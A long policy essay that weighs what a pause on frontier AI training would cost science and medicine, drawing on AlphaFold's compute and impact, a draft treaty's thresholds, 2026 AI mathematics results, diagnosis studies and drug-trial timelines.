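Opponents of restraint can use this result to argue that a pause would sacrifice large gains. If no model can yet do the work unaided, full automation would remain out of reach during a pause. The last few improvements may also be worth a great deal. Suppose a report takes a researcher ten hours. A model writes a draft that meets four-fifths of the requirements, and she spends an hour checking it and four hours fixing it, so she saves five hours. If the next model met every requirement, she would only need the hour of checking and would save nine.

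Advocates can draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The two models at the top of Epoch's index still failed every task, so a high benchmark score is a poor guide to how much work a model can do unaided. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in tests meant to measure economic value are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. If the next models improve mainly on benchmarks, a pause of a year or two would forgo less than their scores suggest. And a draft that fails the employee standard can still save half the working day, as it does for the researcher above.

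The main uncertainty is how soon models would cross the threshold without a pause. The first round's best score of 65 per cent may overstate how close models were because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they may have met the easier requirements first. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that in mid-2026 the best AI agent could complete only 4.17 per cent of a set of freelance projects to a standard a client would pay for, though that agent used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these gaps no longer come from simple errors.

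Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now uses the model to automate part of that work. A pause before Fable 5.1 might have prevented this, but a pause today would not undo it. The model can be useful here despite its mistakes, probably because a person can quickly spot a bad chart and ask for another. Existing models could take over more work of this kind during a pause, but they would help much less where checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it.

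## Does protein structure prediction show that science can gain without frontier scaling?

Narrow models could also keep providing benefits during a pause on frontier training. The most celebrated is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind trained it with about a hundredth of the computation used for the leading language model of its day, and two of its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Advocates of restraint can cite it to support separability, the claim that people could get most of AI's benefits without building ever-larger general models.

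### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA, but finding the structure is much harder. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that solving one structure by experiment costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Since the early 1970s, researchers have solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences.

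Simulating the physics of folding takes too much computation for most proteins. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to use evolution as a guide instead. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may not work unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together in related proteins from other species, which is a clue that they touch.

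Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a neural network that uses these clues in five steps:

1. Software searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each relative and a column for each position. It also looks for similar proteins whose structures are already known.
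2. The network creates a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, to hold its estimates of how they lie relative to each other.
3. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of the network. The design encourages consistent distances: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.
4. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them into a structure.
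5. The network runs several times, taking its previous result as a new input. It also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

AlphaFold 2 had its first independent test in 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. Judges also score predictions from 0 to 100 by the share of amino acids that lie close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, and usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the runners-up scored below 60.

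AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when the databases held fewer than about 30 sequences related to the protein. It also did badly on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

### Fifty years of data

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that experimenters had been filling since the 1970s. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures would cost $13 billion to replace, far more than it cost to train AlphaFold 2. The network also needed billions of protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, its average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points.

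The team also supplemented the archive by having an early version of the network predict about 350,000 more structures. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. This worked only because training on real structures had already made the early version fairly accurate.

CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994, also mattered. It gave researchers an agreed measure of success and kept them from overrating their models by testing them on proteins used to train them. Few scientific problems have both a test like this and a large public archive.

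### How much computation biological models use

Jumper and colleagues do not give a total in FLOP, but their hardware allows an estimate. They used 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Each pair of cores could perform at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and training usually achieves well under the maximum. At 40 per cent:

**64 pairs × 1.2 × 10¹⁴ × 950,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP**

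Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 100 times as much computation as training AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI expects that by the start of 2027 about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than 30,000 times what AlphaFold 2 used.

Its successors take more compute to train because they predict more kinds of things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Training a model of this design takes about 11 days on 128 graphics chips, or roughly 1 to 5 × 10²² FLOP depending on the chip. Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also predicts how tightly a drug will bind, according to IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models*. Its design is similar to AlphaFold 3's, so its training probably took a similar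 amount of compute.

The largest biological models work more like ChatGPT. They learn to fill in or continue sequences of amino acids or DNA, and can then propose new ones. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). Evo 2, which models DNA, has 40 billion parameters, and BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0* reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and by six, a standard approximation that *ProtModernBERT* (2026) applies to protein models, gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Evo 2.

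Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would treat these models very differently if someone wanted to train them from scratch:

| Model | Approximate training computation | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1–5 × 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Boltz-2 | Probably similar to AlphaFold 3 | Probably approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | At the ceiling |
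| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without an exception |
| Frontier language models of 2026 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned |

Even AlphaFold 2 is closer to the first threshold than the estimate suggests, because the estimate covers one training run and the team trained five final networks, plus the early version that supplied extra structures. If all six took the full 11 days, the total was about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral estimates that training took about 50,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, costing some $80,000, which also suggests around 2 × 10²² FLOP at the same 40 per cent efficiency. The draft counts large searches for the best training settings as training runs, so inspectors might have decided that the project as a whole needed approval.

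Getting approval would be a burden. Scher and colleagues would require developers to show the treaty's technical body all their training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the training site and agree in writing before training began. Universities produce most published biological models, and many would struggle to meet these requirements. The rule that monitored training must use approved methods could also delay a new design like AlphaFold 3's, which uses a technique from image generators.

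Biologists could still use every model in the table that they already have, and could adapt them with modest further training. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024, and about one in five is an adapted version of an earlier one.

A higher ceiling would avoid most of these problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three other proposals with thresholds. One would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two, including Aguirre's, would require a licence or monitoring from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban training from 10²⁷. All the biological models discussed above were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

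### What researchers have gained

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with a European research institute, a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures. By an older count from Google DeepMind, over 2 million researchers in 190 countries had used the database. Much of this benefit came from running the model after it was trained. Without the repeated sampling that the team used for the CASP14 competition, AlphaFold 2 needs about a minute on one chip to predict the structure of a typical protein. Predicting 200 million structures at that speed would take more than 3 million chip-hours, roughly 200 times as many as training the model once took. A pause that freed chips from training could therefore help with work of this kind.

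The database's value is better measured by how much more science people do because the structures exist than by what it would have cost to determine them by experiment. At $100,000 a structure, the database would be worth $20 trillion, which is absurd because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tried to measure this for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group. They linked 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, and compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold 2 users submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures and studied more unusual proteins, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers.

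AlphaFold may not have caused all of these differences. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists with similar records, but they could not rule out that better-funded or more ambitious scientists adopted it sooner. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. They also find that the number of new experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold 2 came out. If its users had accounted for 40 per cent of the field's output, and the tool had raised their output by 45 per cent, the total should have risen by 18 per cent unless other scientists cut back. The lack of such a rise suggests that AlphaFold caused much less than the full 45 per cent.

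Hill and Stein better isolate AlphaFold's effect by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with those that did not. Among 570,000 well-studied proteins, only 8 per cent had one before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those proteins but gave the rest their first structure, so if AlphaFold helped, research on the rest should have grown faster. Basic research on them rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others, and the new papers were much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

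This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that they discover more in total. Suppose each group of proteins was the subject of 100 papers a year, and scientists then wrote ten fewer on the familiar group and ten more on the unfamiliar one. Research on the unfamiliar group would rise by 22 per cent relative to the familiar one (110 ÷ 90) with no increase in the total number of papers. The shift could still be valuable if the unfamiliar proteins matter more to disease.

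AlphaFold also makes experiments easier. X-ray measurements don't directly reveal a structure, so scientists often start from a similar known one and adjust it to fit the data. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's work, reports that the share of structures solved this way rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no solved relative. By the end of the study period, more than half of these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction.

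### From laboratories to patients

There is much less evidence that patients have benefited. Papers that build on AlphaFold 2 are about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no such increase for the researchers and laboratories that used it, and a citation in a clinical article doesn't mean that patients benefited. Only 267 of the nearly 41,000 papers that directly cite AlphaFold 2 were clinical.

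Hill and Stein looked for an earlier sign, laboratory tests of whether a potential drug binds to a protein. Three years after AlphaFold's release, they found no increase in these tests on proteins that had gained their first structure. The estimates are noisy and leave out experiments that drug companies keep private, which could be where AlphaFold helps most. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, designs drugs with AlphaFold's successors.

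Newer tools can propose molecules as well as predict protein shapes. According to AI Frontier Digest's *AI Biology Breakthrough*, the research institute Biohub used its ESMFold2 model effectively on five targets in cancer and immunology. A molecule that binds to its target is still an early candidate and may be toxic or do nothing for the disease.

AlphaFold's record is strong evidence that narrow models can help scientists, but it doesn't yet show how much medical benefit a world with only narrow models would get. Hill and Stein think it is too soon to expect AlphaFold to have led to new drugs on the market, or even in clinical trials. Drugs that general models help to design face the same slow trials.

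### Was AlphaFold a special case?

AlphaFold shows that important scientific advances don't always need frontier models. Stopping the growth of language models in 2020 would not have prevented it, and its developers needed less computation than a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed. But one success can't establish the broader claim that scientific progress is separable from frontier scaling, and AlphaFold is famous because it worked. Epoch AI classes only 72 of the 1,196 biological models in its database as notable, and some of those are frontier language models.

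Opponents of restraint can point out that AlphaFold 2 depended on general AI research. It uses a form of attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. One of its training tasks, filling in hidden parts of a sequence, was adapted from Google's language model BERT. It also ran on chips that Google had designed for AI in general. If general research had stopped in 2015, AlphaFold 2 might not have existed.

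But these ideas did not have to come from enormous models. The larger version of the transformer, the attention-based design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, took only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of AlphaFold 2's total. A pause on large training runs would still let researchers find and share ideas like this, but the draft treaty's research bans would deprive narrow models of many such improvements.

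The shortage of suitable problems is a more serious objection. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress when a problem is a bottleneck, is clearly defined, and already has data. Predicting whether a drug will help a patient is also a clearly defined problem, but there is no public archive of 130,000 comparable drug trials to learn from, so someone would have to run the trials.

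Weather forecasting does fit the pattern. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading European physics-based system on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. Training took four weeks on 32 chips, or roughly 10²² FLOP. The public can benefit as soon as forecasters use it, without waiting for anything like a clinical trial. But meteorologists had spent decades collecting the data, and the forecasts still start from an estimate of current conditions that physics-based systems help to produce.

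### Will narrow models need to grow?

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.7-fold a year for protein language models from 2021, and about 2.2-fold a year for specialised models like AlphaFold from 2022, though both rates are very uncertain. At 2.2-fold a year, a line of specialised models that began at 3 × 10²² FLOP would reach the treaty's ceiling in about four and a half years. Protein language models already reached it with ESM3, so a long-lasting cap would constrain them from the start.

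How much biology would lose depends on whether computation limits these models. Epoch AI thinks the quantity and quality of data matter more. The Protein Data Bank grew by about 6.5 per cent in a year when training computation was growing several-fold. couteiral doubts that data is the bottleneck, partly because AI companies have so much money to spend on it, and notes that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, doesn't think so either. But the computation for AlphaFold 2 cost $80,000, which was hardly an obstacle for a large company.

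ESMFold2 is some evidence that scale matters. According to AI Frontier Digest, it predicts antibody interactions better than AlphaFold 3, using a plain transformer with more data and computation instead of AlphaFold's specialised design. Web Directions' *ESMFold2*, a summary of an interview with Biohub's Alex Rives, connects this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enough computation eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. AlphaFold 2 has a lot of such knowledge built in, including its rule about consistent distances.

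If Rives is right, a low compute cap would hold biology back more than AlphaFold 2's modest training suggests. A pause on general models might still do little harm, because ESMFold2 is a larger protein model, not a general assistant. Regulators could protect such work by setting a higher ceiling for biological models, or by making exceptions for medicine that don't require two rival governments to agree.

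### Narrow tools and general agents

Scientists don't always have to choose between narrow and general models, since a general AI agent can read the literature, choose a protein, run AlphaFold and interpret the result. Epoch AI's database has a separate category for research agents that can use biological models in this way.

Agents of this kind make AlphaFold's success less reassuring for advocates of a long pause. Suppose a project once took 82 weeks: 52 to find a protein's shape, 10 to read, plan and analyse, and 20 for other laboratory work. AlphaFold cuts the first part to almost nothing, so the project now takes about 30 weeks. A better folding model would save hardly any more time. A general agent that halved the 10 weeks of reading, planning and analysis would save five weeks, or about 17 per cent of the remaining time. Each success of a narrow model can therefore make general ability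 more valuable, because the remaining tasks are those no narrow model does.

Existing agents could provide some of those five weeks during a pause. To measure what a pause would give up, researchers could give the same design problems to two teams, one with the newest agent and one with last year's, and let both use the same narrow models. If the teams did equally well, the case for separability would look much stronger. Showing only that an agent with AlphaFold beats AlphaFold alone would not help, since people would still have both during a pause.

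### Misuse of narrow models

Narrow biological models can also be dangerous. A model that can design a useful protein or predict how a virus will behave might also help someone make a toxin or a more dangerous virus. The American government recognised this in a 2023 executive order, since revoked. The order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the European Commission could apply its strictest AI rules to ESM3, even though it falls below the automatic threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

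Developers of biological models have done much less than the frontier companies to prevent misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of other biological models. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 left some sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. That helps, but once a model's weights are public, someone with the missing data can train it further and restore much of the lost ability.

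The low cost of these models therefore supports both sides of the argument about restraint. A pause on frontier training would still let scientists build the next AlphaFold, but it would do little to stop anyone from building a dangerous biological model of the same size.

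## What have frontier general models added to science and medicine?

For several years AlphaFold, a narrow model, was the best example of AI solving a famous scientific problem. In 2026 general models began to solve famous problems too. Most of their successes so far are in mathematics, where researchers can check an answer without laboratory experiments or patient trials.

### The unit distance conjecture

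In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found a better arrangement in a grid with whole-number coordinates, where each interior point has 12 others at distance 5: four straight along its row and column, and eight that lie 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives about 6n pairs at distance 1. Starting from a larger distance can give more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

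An OpenAI model proved him wrong in May 2026. It replaced the whole-number grid with more complicated number systems that contain many more of these coincidences. The resulting arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs doesn't reach 2n until there are about 3 × 10²¹ points, so the result has no obvious practical use.

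OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's questions. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because few were likely to doubt Erdős, persist with unusual number systems, and also know the right part of number theory. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the AI used existing mathematical tools, although their use on this problem seems to be new.

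Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The hint "Look for a counterexample" contains about one bit of information, since the main alternative is to look for a proof. Someone without the hints could try every possible series, but each extra bit doubles the number to try. Gowers guesses that this proof needed only a short series, which suits an AI that has encyclopaedic knowledge and doesn't have to choose carefully how to use its time.

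Gowers's measure gives a rough idea of what existing models could still discover during a pause. A frozen model given a thousand times more computation could search through about ten more bits of hints (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That might be enough to solve many neglected problems, but not one that needs a long series of surprising ideas. Gowers thinks that even if AI progress stalled, people would probably find it very hard to compete with existing models at solving problems.

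### What weaker models can do with better software

Until recently, the best AI systems for mathematics were specialised. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (*Automation Without Understanding*, 2026). Two years later, a general model was solving problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

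After OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance problem, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, tried the problem with a publicly available model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cut off the model's internet access and ran it inside software that generates many strategies, looks for flaws in each, and carries the useful parts into the next round. After 15 rounds, the system had written a 22-page draft built on the same central idea as OpenAI's proof.

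This is some evidence that the discovery did not need OpenAI's newest model. But a draft is weaker than a verified proof, and the researchers already knew a counterexample existed, so they had good reason to keep going.

The same software also helped on a broader test of 300 theorems from recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3 per cent of them alone and 54.0 per cent with the software, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68.0 per cent alone. The software therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the models, but it used much more computation. GPT-5.6 Pro might also have improved with the software. The exact scores are uncertain because an automated grader marked the proofs.

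### The Riemann hypothesis

The inputs that make the Riemann zeta function equal zero, called its zeros, determine how prime numbers thin out among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. If he was right, a known formula predicts how many primes there are below any number with only small errors.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It showed that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6 per cent. This did not prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic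 did not expect the method to lead to a full proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. Alpöge chose the general approach, an analogy with a simpler, already solved version of the problem, and Claude did much of the technical work. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

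The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found no hidden assumptions.

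Mathematicians now have to understand the proof. Five days after its release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but the guide still relies on the Lean code for the main inequality. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that extracting the ideas will take years. Existing models can help with that work during a pause.

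Claude's failure by August and success in November don't show how much a few months of AI progress are worth, because the human help also changed. The first attempt had a non-mathematician who mostly typed encouragement, while the second had an expert who guided Claude for months. Giving the August model to Alpöge for the same length of time would separate the effects, but it would be expensive. OpenAI's October release of results is better evidence of what models can do without close guidance. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

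Without AI, the proof might have taken much longer. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But Alessandro Masullo had been working on his own proof without AI, and a draft of more than 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's. Readers using AI soon reported problems in Masullo's draft. If he can fix them, AI may have brought the result forward by only a short time.

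Either way, the practical benefit is small so far. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and engineers did not need to wait for a proof. For example, a 1976 method for testing whether a number is prime was guaranteed to work only if a generalised form of the hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers that form too, so the method is now guaranteed to work. But most software uses a faster, randomised version whose chance of error is already negligible.

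### Linear programming

Discoveries about algorithms can be put to use more directly. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when costs and resource use rise in proportion to the amount of each activity. Companies use it to assign aircraft, blend fuel and run warehouses.

Since 1979 mathematicians have had methods that solve these problems in a reasonable number of steps, but the number of steps could rise with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 an OpenAI model found a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, whose limit on arithmetic steps is the same whether each price has three digits or three thousand.

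The same batch of results included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear programme form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the popular simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that getting from any corner to any other never requires more edges than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. For a cube this gives 6 − 3 = 3, the number of edges on the shortest path between opposite corners.

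Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that exceeded Hirsch's limit by 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether some looser polynomial limit would hold, and OpenAI's model showed that none does. So on some shapes the simplex method would need an enormous number of steps from a badly chosen starting corner, whatever rule it used to choose the next corner.

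Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimisation. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, counts them among a run of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. A computer has checked the proofs, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation or human guidance the model had, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether an older model could have found the proofs.

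Earlier breakthroughs in linear programming had different practical effects. The 1979 method was famous but too slow to be useful. A method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984 led to much faster commercial software within about a decade. OpenAI's algorithm could have either result. Even if it is practical, companies would gain only where existing software is slow, and that software already solves most everyday problems quickly.

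### Who found the enzyme system?

AI's contribution can be harder to identify in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen had already found something very similar. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

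Even if Claude found the system entirely on its own, its contribution would be small, because the Copenhagen team already had the result and would probably have published it. AI would have brought it forward by perhaps a few months. The method could be worth far more than this result, because the same agents could search for systems that nobody else has noticed. Researchers could measure that value by counting the agents' finds that no human group had already made and checking how many proved useful.

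OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, led to a similar dispute. The proof shows that the equations sometimes predict infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If people were already close to the answer, a pause would have delayed the proof less than its fame suggests.

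As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzyme system did. The original CRISPR took decades to reach patients. Japanese scientists noticed its repeated sequences in 1987, experiments showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 researchers turned it into a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points. Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, in 2023. If an AI had found the sequences two years earlier, the treatment might have arrived two years earlier, or no sooner if the later steps depended on other advances.

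### Diagnosis on paper and in clinics

General models could help patients sooner by improving diagnosis, because that doesn't require a new drug. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its MAI-DxO system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests.

| Type of case | AI correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
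| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors could use reference materials, so the comparison was fairer than if they had worked from memory. But in real life they could also call a specialist, examine the patient and wait to see how the illness developed. Real patients may also forget symptoms or describe them badly, which simulated patients don't do. The result for typical emergencies is more useful than the one for very hard cases, because few people have illnesses unusual enough to be reported in a medical journal.

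Accuracy on the hardest cases does not seem to depend on the newest models. In June 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system in which a general model plays several doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another, on cases from the same journal. With OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, it got up to 85.5 per cent right. Doctors who could not look anything up got 20 per cent right. The two studies may have used different cases, so the small difference between 85.5 and 83 per cent means little. If these scores carry over to hospitals, a pause in late 2026 would preserve most of this benefit.

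Trials with real patients show smaller effects. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. But the share of patients who later said they felt better did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a large study can miss a real benefit. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so clinics could keep adopting tools like this during a pause.

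Some of the best evidence from patients comes from narrow AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, software trained to read breast scans helped radiologists find 29 per cent more cancers while cutting their reading workload by 44 per cent. The first women joined in 2021, and the researchers published the final results in 2026. A better model released halfway through the trial would have needed its own tests.

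### From a molecule to a medicine

Drugs take longer still. A team must choose a target in the body, find a molecule that affects it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check whether it is safe in people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients. Regulators review the results before doctors can prescribe it. An American industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that the path from phase 1 to approval took 10.5 years on average, and that only 7.9 per cent of drugs completed it.

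Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 75 molecules from AI-focused drug companies that had entered human trials by the end of 2023, of which 67 were still in trials. That count is now three years old. Of the 24 molecules that had finished phase 1, 21 had succeeded, compared with about half of drugs in general. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, compared with 29 per cent. If those rates held, and AI drugs did as well as others in phase 3 and at approval, their chance of reaching patients would be:

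**0.875 × 0.40 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.18**

That is more than twice the usual 7.9 per cent. The phase 2 figure is weak evidence, though, because ten ordinary drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. Phase 2 is also where most drugs fail, usually because the target has too little effect on the disease, so AI that designs better molecules for the wrong targets would not help much.

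Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the most advanced drugs for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The groups were small, and the drug still needed larger trials. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests, but then spent several more years on human trials before publishing this result.

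Insilico and most of the other companies in the 2024 count used models specialised in biology and chemistry. The drugs now in trials are therefore weak evidence of what frontier general models can do for medicine. Molecules that scientists find with the general models of 2026 would mostly reach patients in the late 2030s.

### What would a delay in discovery do to treatments?

Pausing AI for two years could delay some new drugs by less than two years. Suppose a team starts today and needs four years of discovery work with existing models. Without a pause, a better model arrives after one year and doubles the team's speed. The remaining three years of work then take 18 months, so discovery takes 2.5 years in total. With a two-year pause, the better model arrives after three years and discovery takes 3.5 years, so the drug enters trials one year later than it would have without the pause.

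| Situation | Delay from a one-year pause | Delay from a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Only a future model could find the drug | 1 year | 2 years |
| The next model would double the team's speed | 6 months | 1 year |
| Trials are full, with good candidates already waiting | Little or none | Little or none |

The last row may describe much of the industry today, since trials cost far more than designing a molecule. But better models could help by choosing which waiting candidates to test first. If a model raised a trial's chance of success from 8 to 10 per cent, a company that started 50 trials a year would eventually get five drugs from each year's trials instead of four. A two-year pause would then mean about two fewer drugs, even though no trial started late.

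General models might also shorten clinical trials by finding suitable patients or preparing documents for regulators, and existing models can already do some of this. But they cannot make a disease progress faster, so if a trial needs three years to show whether patients live longer, models cannot shorten that period.

### Does science depend on frontier scaling?

The discoveries of 2026 weaken the claim that narrow models are enough for science. The unit distance problem came from geometry, but its solution needed advanced number theory. A model trained only on geometry would have lacked that knowledge, and nobody would have thought to train one on both fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also drew on a huge range of mathematics. Opponents of restraint can reasonably argue that many problems in biology also have solutions in fields that the specialists don't know. If so, a long pause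 would forgo discoveries that narrow models like AlphaFold could not make, and nobody would ever learn what they were.

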